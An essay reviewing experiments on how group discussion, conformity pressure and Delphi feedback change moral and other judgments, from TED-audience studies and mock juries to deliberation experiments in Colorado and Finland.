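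People who give middling ratings are usually less certain than people at the extremes, but 29 percent of those who chose a 5 on abortion rated their confidence at 8 or higher. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays". On the hidden-diagnosis panel, only the panelist at 6 could be one, if she is confident in her rating.

The experiment doesn't show that putting a confident moderate in every group would help groups agree, because nobody assigned confidence at random. Confident moderates may have thought about the question for years, or may just be pleasant to talk to. To test the idea, researchers would have to place such people in randomly chosen groups and compare these with the rest. Even if the groups with moderates agreed more often, that wouldn't make a moderate answer right, since the convener might have influenced the answer by choosing who was in the group.

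### What the audience believed afterwards

People sometimes give a less extreme answer the second time because their first was a little careless. To see how much of the shift this could explain, Navajas and colleagues had 98 students in Buenos Aires rate the same four cases twice without discussing them. In between, the students guessed which of two cities had more people. Among those with extreme views, 12.8 percent changed their rating, compared with 45.5 percent in the live audience, who had discussed the cases.

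The private ratings also suggest that members who agreed had been influenced by the other side. In groups that reached agreement, the first rating of the member at one extreme carried about a third of the weight in predicting the second rating of the member at the other. This influence was close to zero in groups that failed to agree and in artificial groups assembled from the students who had not talked. The influence was stronger when the middle member was confident.

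But the audience as a whole did not become less divided. The table gives the mean rating for each case in Buenos Aires, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

| Case | Private, before | Shared ratings of groups that agreed | Private, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings | 2.3 (3.1) | 2.5 (2.7) | 3.0 (3.4) |
| Crying baby | 4.1 (3.7) | 4.5 (2.8) | 4.6 (3.5) |
| Abortion | 5.0 (3.9) | 4.6 (3.5) | 4.7 (4.2) |
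| Deleting the AI | 6.6 (3.4) | 7.2 (2.9) | 6.8 (3.7) |

The last column shows that the spread of private verdicts rose on three cases and fell slightly on one. The first two columns alone would suggest that discussion had narrowed disagreement on all four.

The shared ratings are less spread out partly because each one stands for three people, and averages of three ratings vary less than individual ratings. If every group had averaged its members' first ratings on abortion, the standard deviation of the group ratings would have been about 2.3. It was 3.5, so the groups differed from one another much more than they would have with averaging. Selection explains some of this, since three people who all start at 10 agree easily and three who start far apart often write an X. Some groups may also have adopted one member's view instead of compromising.

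People may therefore have moved closer to the two others in their group while the groups moved apart, like the two panels in the earlier example that ended at 3 and 8.

Discussion also didn't consistently make groups more moderate or more extreme. In 41.1 percent of the discussions, the average private rating moved away from the middle of the scale, which is group polarization. In 42.5 percent it moved toward the middle, and in the rest it did not change. The shifts toward the middle were larger, averaging 1.5 points compared with 1.1 for shifts away from it.

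An influential middle member can make a group more moderate or more extreme. If the ratings are 0, 5 and 10, she pulls both extremes inward. If they are 0, 9 and 10, the average is 6.3, so a group that follows her to 9 becomes more extreme. Among groups that agreed, those with lopsided ratings were indeed less likely to moderate.

People also became more confident, by about half a point on the ten-point scale if their group agreed and by 0.2 points if it did not. Two minutes of discussion with two other audience members gives little reason to be more confident about abortion, although someone who heard the other side's best argument and found it weak may be entitled to some of the increase.

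The samples were very large, but Navajas and colleagues dropped every group with a missing answer sheet, which removed about a third of the participants in Buenos Aires and almost half in Vancouver. People who attend TED events may be unusually willing to consider a stranger's opinion. The researchers could not record the discussions, so they inferred mediation from the ratings. The comparison with students who did not talk was not randomized, and those students were younger than the audience and sat in classrooms.

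### Groups that accept more harm than their members

*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) reports two German experiments in which groups judged cases differently from their individual members. A utilitarian judges an action by its consequences for everyone, and may therefore accept breaking a promise, or even killing someone, if enough other people benefit. On the opposing, deontological view, some rules hold whatever the consequences. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes both experiments in detail and includes an earlier manuscript of the article.

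The first experiment took place in a laboratory in Munich, with 73 people in 16 groups of four or five. They judged 16 cases in which a character breaks a rule for the sake of a larger benefit. Half were standard sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone kills one person to save several. The other half were closer to ordinary life. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, and ignores it so that a trade agreement worth 10,000 jobs can go through. Participants first privately rated how acceptable the character's action was in each case, from 1 to 7. Each group then discussed eight of the cases, for up to three minutes each, and settled on a shared rating. Finally, everyone rated all 16 privately again.

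The groups' shared ratings averaged 4.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.99 for the same people's first private ratings of the cases chosen for discussion. The difference was small but statistically clear. In the model, the odds of a higher rating were about 45 percent greater for groups than for individuals. Groups also mostly followed their members, giving higher shared ratings where most members had leaned toward accepting such actions beforehand.

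The shift disappeared when participants went back to rating alone. Their second private ratings did not differ from their first, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about 16 times more likely if the ratings had not changed than if they had. The result was the same for cases they had discussed and cases they had not.

### Why the last private verdict matters

Keshmirian set out in advance what several explanations would predict for the group's rating and for the private ratings that followed.

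| Explanation | Group's rating, compared with first private ratings | Later private ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Members want to look principled | Less utilitarian | Back to the first ratings |
| Members reason better together | More utilitarian | Stay with the group |
| Breaking a rule feels less stressful in company | More utilitarian | Back to the first ratings |
| Members go along to avoid standing out | Toward the majority | Back to the first ratings |
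| Members take the majority's view as evidence | Toward the majority | Stay with the group |

A reason that convinced a member in the meeting should still convince her when she is alone. If members abandon the group's verdict when asked again in private, then reasons probably didn't persuade them. Keeping the verdict is weaker evidence that reasons did, because members can defer to a majority in private too.

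By this test, the first Munich experiment is evidence for conformity, or at least for something other than persuasion. Keshmirian concludes that members agreed to a group judgment they did not necessarily accept.

But there are other explanations. The groups had to produce a single number, so some members may have compromised to let everyone move on to the next case. Keshmirian allows for this possibility, which need not involve social pressure, since the instructions asked for agreement. People may also have remembered their first ratings and repeated them, particularly as they had only 30 seconds per case by then.

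The comparison is also between averages, which can hide changes in individual judgments. If one member moves from 2 to 4 and another from 6 to 4, the average stays the same even though both changed their minds and now agree. This may be why the experiments in Munich and Buenos Aires seem to conflict. In Buenos Aires, Navajas and colleagues followed individuals at the extremes and found that many of them moved, whereas the question in Munich was whether the average had moved, so both findings could be true of the same panel.

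### A second experiment, with less certain results

During the pandemic, Keshmirian repeated the experiment over Zoom with 70 people in 15 groups. They judged eight cases from the first experiment. She had picked these for the size of their effects, which made a second positive result more likely. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in groups and 4.01 in private afterwards.

More than half of the increase therefore remained at the end. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the earlier two, so the data are compatible with either a full return to the first ratings or a lasting change. Some of the test statistics in the thesis repeat those of the first experiment and do not match the p-values printed beside them, which is another reason to rely on the averages.

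After each stage of the second experiment, participants answered ten questions about how anxious they felt. They reported less anxiety after the group discussions than after their first private ratings, which Keshmirian takes as support for the idea that being in a group makes it easier to approve of breaking a rule. But anxiety was even lower after the last private stage, when ratings had, if anything, become slightly less utilitarian. If less stress made people more utilitarian, their last private ratings should have been the most utilitarian. She acknowledges this puzzle. People may simply have relaxed as they got used to the experiment, but the study couldn't check this because it had no group that rated the cases three times without talking. The preregistration also listed the first two explanations in the table but not the one about stress.

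### Later studies disagree

Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies, with the same three stages and ten dilemmas, that found no shift toward utilitarian verdicts. Germar asked participants whether each option was morally acceptable and whether it was morally required. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than their members had individually. He calls this agreeing on the least common denominator.

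A panel can narrow its disagreement in this way without resolving the case. The twelve panelists might all agree that telling the daughter and keeping the secret are both acceptable, and that the assistant is obliged to do neither. Nobody has had to give up much, and the convener still doesn't know what the assistant should do. A convener who asks only how acceptable an action is will miss the problem, because the ratings will rise and the panel will look more united about an option that some members have merely stopped objecting to.

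Germar also found that group verdicts moved further toward the majority's initial view, and that members' later private verdicts did change. The second finding contradicts the first Munich experiment. Keshmirian herself accepts that such changes can last, citing an experiment by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda (2021) in which discussion shifted people's decisions about dividing resources by drawing attention to the worst off. Discussion might have a more lasting effect when it brings up a person members had overlooked than when it goes over a dilemma that already states every consequence.

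The preprint *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* supports the original finding but not the explanation. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, someone who approves of the killing may care a lot about the lives saved, care little about the rule against killing, or just prefer acting to standing by. The preprint's statistical model separates these possibilities. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less concerned about moral norms and no more inclined to act. If that is right, groups still care about rules as much as individuals do, but may spend more time on consequences, which are easy to count and compare aloud.

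The shift also appears in language models. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared six models judging moral dilemmas alone with the same models discussing them in pairs or threes. The groups were again more utilitarian.

None of these studies can show whether the groups judged better. Calling the shift an improvement assumes that people give too little weight to consequences. A 1982 comparison by Nichols and Day, which Keshmirian cites, has a similar problem. It found that groups showed more advanced moral reasoning than individuals on a standard test, but that test scores answers against a particular theory of how moral thinking matures. Someone who rejects the theory has no reason to treat a higher score as better judgment.

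Participants also gave their final private verdicts in the same session as the discussion, and they may not have held the same views a few days later.

### When the answer can be checked

The evidence for discussion is much stronger for questions that have a correct answer. Before turning to moral cases, some of the same researchers used almost the same procedure on general knowledge. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and co-authors, 2018) describes an experiment in which members of a live audience answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. Researchers can't test the accuracy of judgments about abortion in this way, because they have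 no reference answer to compare them with.

Similar results come from crowd work, in which people earn small sums online for labeling sentences, images or posts. Usually several workers label each item separately and the majority decides, which is independent polling on a large scale. Majority voting fails on hard items if most workers make the same mistake.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and co-authors, 2019) had workers who disagreed about an item argue about it in a live text chat. In one task, workers decided what a sentence states about the relation between a person and a place. Discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for an older system that allowed much less back-and-forth. On another task, adapted from a word-association game, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent.

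In tasks like these, workers often go wrong because they have missed a word or misread the instructions. When a partner points this out, the worker can look again and see that the partner is right. A panelist who hears that she has given too little weight to the father's privacy cannot check the claim this way.

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and co-authors (2018) let crowd workers deliberate on two tasks. The first, again about relations stated in sentences, was largely objective. The second, deciding whether a product review was sarcastic, left more room for judgment. Discussion could improve accuracy but did not settle every case. Whether workers came to agree depended on how divided they had been at first and why, and on how much and how well they discussed the case.

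The reason for the disagreement seems the most useful of these to a convener, because she can ask about it before the panel meets. If panelists have pictured different diseases, a discussion, or even a clearer description of the case, could lead them to agree for a good reason. If they weigh loyalty differently, the results on sentences and word games give no reason to expect that discussion will make their judgments more accurate.

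Content moderation, deciding which posts a platform should remove, mixes questions that may have a fairly clear answer, such as whether a post contains a threat, with questions that often don't, such as whether a cruel joke should stay up. *Digital Juries* (Fan and Zhang, 2020) had ordinary users decide such cases in small juries, which either voted without seeing each other's votes or deliberated. The study asked jurors how legitimate the process was and did not score their verdicts against an answer key. Jurors considered the process fairer than the platforms' usual methods, but disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

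People can apply that standard to a contested case because they can judge a procedure fair without agreeing on the right outcome. But it doesn't measure accuracy, so a platform that adopted juries because users found them fair would still not know whether the juries were removing the right posts.

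## Experiments that separate social pressure from argument

In an ordinary discussion, members hear one another's verdicts and reasons together, which makes it hard to tell which of the two moved them.

Psychologists can separate social pressure from argument by hiring actors to pose as participants and state a verdict without giving reasons. The real participant answers last.

### Verdicts without reasons

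The method comes from Solomon Asch, an American psychologist who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but when actors posing as participants all gave the same wrong answer, the real participants went along with them in about a third of the trials. *Do As I Do And As I Say* (Alshaalan, 2022) reports that people went along 3 percent of the time with one actor, 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three or more.

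Kundu and Cummins applied the method to moral dilemmas in 2013. According to Alshaalan, participants said aloud how permissible 12 actions were, either alone or with three actors who gave the opposite of the usual answer. Those with the actors judged normally acceptable actions less permissible and normally unacceptable ones more permissible.

Paruzel-Czachura (2024) reports what share of participants moved in a similar experiment on Zoom with 120 Polish adults. Some participants answered alone and others answered after four actors, but everyone answered aloud with cameras on. On eight dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people in earlier studies had rejected. The table shows five of these dilemmas.

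| Is it acceptable to... | Actors' answer | "Yes" when alone | "Yes" after the actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| take a healthy man's organs against his will to save five patients? | Yes | 0% | 15% |
| stop one patient's life-saving dialysis to spare two others nausea? | Yes | 5% | 23% |
| keep a waiter from accidentally poisoning a tyrant? | Yes | 60% | 68% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb? | No | 78% | 62% |
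| shoot a dying sailor so that the crew has enough oxygen? | No | 68% | 57% |

The actors moved answers by about 14 percentage points on average across the eight dilemmas. All eight shifts went in the expected direction, though only four were statistically significant. Most people therefore kept the usual view even when four strangers disagreed. Still, roughly one person in seven approved of taking the healthy man's organs after hearing four others say yes without giving reasons, whereas nobody who answered alone approved.

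*Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024) reports a higher figure. In one experiment, 103 Polish students judged at home whether the people in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they judged the same people aloud, each time after three actors had contradicted the student's earlier answer. The students changed 43 percent of their verdicts. British students did the same task in virtual reality, with avatars in place of actors. They changed 30 percent of their verdicts if they believed that people controlled the avatars and 26 percent if they believed that an AI did.

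These percentages are hard to interpret because no group judged the stories twice without pressure. The actors always contradicted the first answer, so every change of mind counted as conformity, even when a student had just wavered. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between ratings made roughly a week apart. But even with a correlation of 0.65, about 27 percent of people would switch sides the second time, if ratings follow a bell curve and half the people fall on each side of the middle. The true figure is probably lower, since most of the stories did not divide people so evenly, but wavering could still explain a good part of the changes of mind in the avatar experiment. The 14-point difference in the Zoom experiment is a better guide to the effect of pressure, because that experiment compared people who faced the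 actors with people who did not.

Neither experiment shows whether people privately believed what they had said aloud, since nobody asked them again afterwards.

### Do moral verdicts yield less than others?

In *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012) compared violations of moral norms, social conventions and norms of decency, and found that people conform even on moral norms, especially when the others are physically present. According to Alshaalan, people who sat face to face with actors gave way to them significantly less on moral norms than on the other two kinds. We might expect this difference, because people often regard their moral views as part of who they are.

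Small children show a similar difference. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) had 132 preschoolers judge various acts and the length of lines before and after watching two other children give consistently wrong answers. The preschoolers conformed on everything, but more on social conventions than on moral questions or line length.

Bocian and colleagues found a more complicated pattern. Students facing live actors changed 32 percent of their verdicts about people who had harmed someone and 36 percent about people who had broken a social convention, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, but between 46 and 52 percent for unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and violations of sanctity. The pattern was much weaker with avatars. If the pattern is real, people should also change their verdicts easily on the hidden diagnosis, because that case is mostly about loyalty and candor.

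The strength of a person's conviction may matter more than the topic. Alshaalan describes two 2003 studies in which Hornsey and co-authors told people that most others agreed or disagreed with them about gay rights or about a government apology to Aboriginal Australians. In private, this affected what people were willing to do only if their moral convictions were weak. In public, people with strong convictions were, if anything, slightly more inclined to act against the majority. When a moral panel converges, the members who changed their positions may be mainly those with the weakest convictions.

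### A number on a screen

A convener who wants to avoid this pressure could keep members apart and send them a summary of the others' verdicts, but the summary can also exert pressure. In an online experiment by Kelly and colleagues (2017), 592 Americans each judged one of two stories, about a family that eats its dead dog or about lifeboat passengers who sacrifice an injured man. Some of those who read about the dog were told that 58 earlier participants had found the act condemnable, while others were told that 58 had found it acceptable. Both statements were true because each left out how many had disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 10, the two groups' ratings differed by about 1.3 points, and the difference was nearly the same for the lifeboat story. A convener could therefore shift a panel's ratings by more than a point by choosing which accurate count to report.

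The position the majority favors may also matter. In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) showed participants made-up figures on how others had answered dilemmas that set a moral rule against a better outcome. Participants conformed strongly to majorities that favored the rule and very little to majorities that favored the outcome. Bostyn and Roets think people are reluctant to look like someone who would sacrifice one person to save several. In the Zoom experiment, however, the actors moved people about as far toward accepting an action as toward rejecting it, but not all of those dilemmas clearly set a rule against an outcome.

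Peers also influence decisions about punishment. Punitive peers raised people's support for punishment by up to 40 percent, according to Brown University's press release *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments* (2019).

Bocian and colleagues suspect that people follow a bare verdict because they take it as evidence (informational influence), not because they want approval (normative influence). They reason that students should not care whether an AI approves of them. That seems plausible, though some of those students may just have been wavering.

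Kelly and colleagues added reasons in a second experiment with about 1,000 people. Participants read that 75 others had condemned or accepted the act, together with either a calm argument or an angry or emotional remark. Ratings moved toward the stated view by 1.1 points on one story and 0.9 on the other with the argument, but only 0.3 and 0.1 with the remark. The number of others was the same in both conditions, so people were responding to the quality of the reason. However, nobody saw an argument without also being told how many people held the view, so the experiment can't show what an argument does by itself.

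### Two theories of group polarization

Researchers of group polarization have studied the same question for longer. In 1961 James Stoner found that groups recommended riskier choices than their members had recommended alone. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that discussion can also strengthen attitudes that don't involve risk. French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew.

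According to persuasive-arguments theory, such shifts happen because members hear new arguments from one another. According to its main rival, social comparison theory, they happen because members learn where the others stand. People like to think that they hold the admired view at least as firmly as their peers. Suppose three panelists rate the hidden diagnosis 6, 7 and 8, and each thinks she is unusually loyal to the father because she believes most people would say 5. Once they compare ratings, the panelist at 6 learns she is the least loyal of the three and moves to 8.

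To tell the theories apart, researchers can give people the others' ratings without the arguments, or the arguments without the ratings.

Burnstein and Vinokur separated social pressure from argument in several ways, mostly with dilemmas about risk. In one experiment, group members knew that a speaker might be defending a position she did not hold, so they heard her arguments but could not work out her real choice. Their own choices still shifted. In another experiment, run with Yaacov Trope, they varied how many arguments people received and whether people also learned the others' choices. The size of the shift depended on the number of arguments, and knowing the others' choices added little.

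People sometimes shift after seeing only other people's choices, which is hard to explain if arguments cause the shift. Burnstein and Vinokur suspected that someone who learns that others disagree starts to think of reasons the others might have had. In 1975 they showed people the others' choices, then had some of them write arguments about the same dilemma and the rest write about a different one. A third group wrote about the dilemma without seeing anyone's choice. Only those who saw the choices and had time to think about that dilemma shifted.

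This does not rule out social comparison, because people who are busy writing about another dilemma also have less opportunity to dwell on how their answer differs from everyone else's. Other psychologists, including Glenn Sanders, Robert Baron and David Myers, continued to defend social comparison. Myers found that people who saw only the average or distribution of others' answers did shift, although usually not by much.

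### What Isenberg's meta-analysis settles

Daniel Isenberg's *Group Polarization* (1986) is a meta-analysis of 33 effects from 21 published articles. He expressed each effect as a correlation, which is 0 if the supposed cause is unrelated to the shift and 1 if it predicts the shift perfectly. The average was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Isenberg concluded that both processes occur, often together, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect.

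The two average correlations come from different experiments with different measures, so squaring them doesn't show that arguments explain 56 percent of polarization and comparison 19 percent. Some tests of persuasive-arguments theory, for instance, correlated the balance of arguments on each dilemma with the average shift on that dilemma. Averaging removes differences between individuals, so these correlations come out higher than they would for single people. The figures do show that comparison alone can polarize a group, and that an account of polarization without arguments would leave out a great deal. They don't show that groups reach better verdicts when arguments cause the shift, since those arguments may be a lopsided sample.

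The balance between social pressure and argument probably also depends on the question. In 1987 Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller had mock juries set either compensatory damages, which repay a victim's loss, or exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer. Jurors discussing compensation mostly exchanged facts and arguments about the case, while those discussing punishment appealed more to norms and to other members' preferences, particularly when the verdict had to be unanimous. Moral panels resemble the juries that discussed punishment, so Isenberg's averages may overstate how much arguments matter in them.

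### Juries that punish more than their members

*Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman, describes a much larger experiment on punishment. More than 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed over 500 mock juries of six. They considered lawsuits in which a company had injured someone, and judged how severely to punish the company. Each juror first recorded a private verdict, and the jury then tried to reach a unanimous one. Some juries gave their verdicts as a rating from 0 to 8, and others as a sum of money.

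On the rating scale, discussion produced group polarization in both directions. Juries whose median member initially wanted fairly severe punishment tended to settle on a rating more severe than that median, while juries that started out lenient became more lenient.

The results for sums of money were different. Juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of what their members had wanted, and in 27 percent of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had proposed alone. Schkade and colleagues suggest that it is easier to argue for a larger award than for a smaller one. A juror who wants to punish a careless company can say that the award must be large enough to hurt, while a juror who wants to award less may sound as if she is excusing the company. If so, the increase reflects which position is easier to argue and is not evidence that the larger award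 is right.

Discussion also made awards less predictable from one jury to the next. Although the members of every jury that reached a verdict had come to agree, a defendant would have been less certain of a jury's award than of a typical juror's. A panel's unanimity is a poor basis for a rule if a second panel would have agreed just as firmly on something else.

### Two cities in Colorado

Schkade and Sunstein worked with the psychologist Reid Hastie on a study of political questions, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited about 60 people in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and screened out those whose politics did not fit their city. Ten groups, usually of six, discussed whether the United States should sign a climate treaty, whether employers should practice affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex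 couples. Each group tried to agree on an answer to each question, and members rated the proposals privately before and after the discussion.

On all three questions, Boulder's groups became more liberal and Colorado Springs' groups more conservative. This widened the gap between the two cities, while members of each group moved closer to one another. The private ratings showed the same changes, so people were not merely going along in public.

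The hidden-diagnosis panel shows how misleading this is. Suppose the convener puts the seven who favor secrecy in one room and the five who favor telling in another. The standard deviation is 1.2 in the first room and 0.7 in the second. After discussion, everyone in the first room says 9 and everyone in the second says 1. Anyone who saw only one of the rooms would report a complete success, but the standard deviation of all twelve ratings has risen from 3.1 to 3.9, and the overall mean is still 5.67.

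A convener may accidentally choose panelists who already lean the same way, for example by drawing an ethics committee from one hospital or recruiting volunteers through a single newsletter. The members will probably disagree a little at first and less after deliberating. Unless the convener also runs a panel somewhere else, she cannot know whether people there would have converged on the opposite answer. A private final ballot does not help, because Colorado's participants voted privately and still converged.

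Sunstein had already argued in *The Law of Group Polarization*, a 1999 working paper, that deliberating groups will predictably polarize. He was especially worried about like-minded people who talk only to one another. But he did not think polarization always leads to error. Opponents of slavery, for example, were right, and they presumably became more extreme by talking to one another. He also noted that people whom others ignore may need to talk among themselves before they can make their case to anyone else.

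"Law" is nevertheless too strong a word, since groups of three in Buenos Aires moved toward the middle of the scale about as often as away from it. The Colorado study was also small and had no comparison group that skipped the discussion. Regression to the mean, a common objection to such studies, does not explain its result, however. People chosen for strong views tend to give milder answers the next time, because some of them felt more strongly than usual when first asked. That would have made Colorado's groups look more moderate, but they became more extreme.

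A better objection is that the groups had little time, no briefing materials and no moderator. James Fishkin and other advocates of organized deliberation say such discussion is just talk among like-minded people, and deliberative polls, which use moderators and mixed groups, polarize much less regularly.

### Like-minded groups in Finland

In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested whether better rules would help (*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, 2015). They recruited about 200 people whose survey answers put them clearly on the permissive or restrictive side of the immigration debate, and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Everyone received background information and rules for respectful discussion, and a trained facilitator made sure each member could speak. The groups did not have to agree on anything.

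According to Sunstein's law, the restrictive groups should have become more restrictive. They became more permissive instead, even though none of their members had started on the permissive side. The permissive groups changed little, so the like-minded groups did not polarize overall.

Lindell and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives the Polarisation and Moderation of Opinions?*, followed the participants of this experiment individually. Although good rules had prevented a general drift, some participants became more extreme and others became more moderate.

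The restrictive groups may also have shifted because participants guessed that the university running the event favored tolerance, and softened their answers to match. Since the researchers had selected people for clear views, some would have given milder answers anyway.

*Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (2019), by Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund, reports an experiment in which like-minded groups discussed the position of the Swedish language in Finland, another subject on which Finns have firm opinions. Some of the groups, chosen at random, had discussion rules and a facilitator. Only the groups without them polarized. Wavering and a wish to please the university should have affected both kinds of group, so they cannot easily explain the difference.

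The American and Finnish experiments differed in three respects that a convener can control.

| Experiment | Who was in each group | Rules and facilitator | Joint verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | People not sorted by opinion | No | Unanimous | High ratings rose and low ones fell |
| Colorado | Like-minded people | No | Groups tried to agree | Both cities became more extreme |
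| Finland, immigration | Like-minded or mixed | Yes | None | No general polarization |
| Finland, Swedish language | Like-minded people | In some groups | None | Polarization only without rules |

Mixing opinions within a group may not be enough to prevent polarization, since the punitive-damages juries polarized even though nobody had sorted their members by opinion. The language experiment is the best evidence for rules, because its groups were alike in other respects, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure worked. The facilitator may have drawn out members with doubts, or the rules may have encouraged people to consider arguments that nobody present believed. Either explanation would fit persuasive-arguments theory, since both would widen the range of arguments a like-minded group hears. A facilitator can also push a group toward her own view, so a lack of polarization does not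 by itself prove that the discussion was fair.

Nobody has tested the effect of requiring a joint verdict as cleanly. The American groups that polarized most clearly had to agree or at least try to, while the Finnish groups did not have to, but the two sets of groups also differed in country, topic and length of discussion. Kaplan and Miller's juries suggest the requirement matters, because members who needed unanimity relied more on social pressure when they discussed punishment. A hospital ethics committee that must sign a single recommendation therefore cannot assume that a good facilitator will protect it as well as one protected the Finnish groups. It would be safer for members to rate the case privately after the discussion but before anyone drafts the recommendation.

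## Delphi studies: what makes anonymous panelists change their answers

Panelists in a Delphi study answer by private questionnaire, so nobody has to contradict a retired judge in person. But they still learn how the others answered. A panelist who gave the hidden diagnosis a 2 reads that the median is 6.5 and must decide whether to change her answer. If people conformed only because of faces, voices and reputations, they should stop conforming in these studies.

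Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed social psychology and concluded that some social pressure remains even when panelists are anonymous. Panelists may still want to side with the majority, or may take its size as evidence that it is right. Status can also regain influence if panelists report how confident they are, because others may defer to a confident panelist who knows no more than they do.

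### Accuracy on questions that have answers

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, restate the results of their 1999 review. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons and less accurate in one, with one tie. They were more accurate than the average answer of people questioned separately in twelve comparisons and less accurate in two, with two ties.

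Delphi's twelve-to-two record against independent elicitation may come partly from having panelists answer at least twice, since a second attempt might help even if nobody sees anyone else's answer. Boje and Murnighan in 1982 and Parenté and co-authors in 1984 tested this with control groups who answered repeatedly without feedback. Rowe and Wright conclude from these experiments that feedback added nothing or even made the answers worse. They point out that the feedback in most Delphi experiments was only a mean or a median, which gives panelists little to learn from. Still, a convener could get some of Delphi's benefit by polling her panel twice, a week apart, and showing them nothing in between.

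All of these results come from questions whose answers researchers could look up or wait for, such as almanac questions and forecasts. Even on these questions, Delphi helped some panels and hurt others. In 1971 Jolson and Rossow gave almanac questions to the staff of a computing company and to naval personnel. Over the rounds, both panels became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on others. A panelist who knows nothing about a subject has good reason to move toward the average, but the average is no better than her own guess if the other panelists know nothing either.

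It is hard to say which panelists' expertise would cover the hidden diagnosis. A geriatrician knows how quickly the father's illness is likely to progress, but she has no obvious advantage in judging whether his wish to keep it secret outweighs his daughter's interest in knowing.

### Statistics and written reasons

Rowe and Wright ran an experiment in 1996 in which people forecast economic and political events over several rounds. Between rounds, some saw the group's means and medians, some saw other panelists' reasons without any averages, and some saw nothing before answering again. Accuracy improved most among people who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to move them closer to what happened. People who saw only statistics made larger changes, which did not tend to make them more accurate.

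Rowe and Wright infer that social pressure moves people more than information does, but that information moves them in a better direction. Their inference about direction is convincing. I find the one about pressure less so, because people who saw no feedback had no majority to conform to, yet they also changed their answers more than those who saw reasons. Perhaps people waver a good deal when asked the same question twice, and reading others' reasons steadies them by reminding them why they gave their first answer.

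A randomized experiment by Meijering and Tobi (2016) comes closer to separating the two influences. They showed every panelist the others' reasons, but only some also saw summary statistics. According to Brookes and colleagues, whose own trials are described below, both groups changed their answers by about the same amount, but those who saw only reasons agreed less at the end. If so, the statistics must have affected where people moved. Panelists who were going to revise anyway probably used the statistics to see where the group's center was and revised toward it.

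Rowe and Wright recommend showing panelists both the average and everyone's reasons, which is sensible for forecasts. On a moral question, though, the convener cannot check whether the extra agreement that comes with the average is an improvement. She could circulate the reasons first, collect new ratings, and only then show the distribution and ask again. If the twelve panelists converge only after the last step, she has grounds to suspect that seeing the distribution changed their answers.

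### How strongly the majority pulls

Anonymity does not remove the majority's influence on Delphi panelists. Two experiments found that panelists who changed their answers were more likely to move toward the majority than away from it, according to *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020). The first, *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005), studied majority influence, expertise and confidence. The second, *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011), examined whether Delphi improves forecasts or simply makes forecasters agree.

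The evidence on which panelists change their answers is mixed. Several experiments, including some by Rowe and Wright, found that panelists with more expertise changed their answers less. Neither Bolger's 2011 study nor Barrios and colleagues found that a panelist's characteristics predicted whether she would change her answer.

Barrios and colleagues analyzed five real Delphi studies about schizophrenia, which gave them much more data than the laboratory experiments. In the second round, psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, social workers and occupational therapists said whether each of 160 to 184 aspects of patients' functioning was relevant to their work. In the third round, they saw their own earlier answers and the percentage of the panel that had called each aspect relevant, then judged each one again. The 628 people who finished both rounds left 88.8 percent of their answers unchanged.

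Items that at least 75 percent of the panel had called relevant usually gained support in the third round, while items below that level usually lost it. The odds of gaining support were about 15 times higher for items that met the 75 percent threshold than for those that didn't.

Among the items above the line, roughly 46 percent of the answers that had disagreed with the majority switched to its side, while 4 percent of the answers that had agreed with it switched away. These two percentages exaggerate the majority's pull, because the same number of switches is a much larger share of a small minority than of a large majority. Of all answers about these items, 5.5 percent moved toward the majority and 3.7 percent moved away, a net gain of 1.8 percentage points for the majority. Because no comparison group answered again without seeing percentages, nobody can say how much of this small gain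 came from the feedback.

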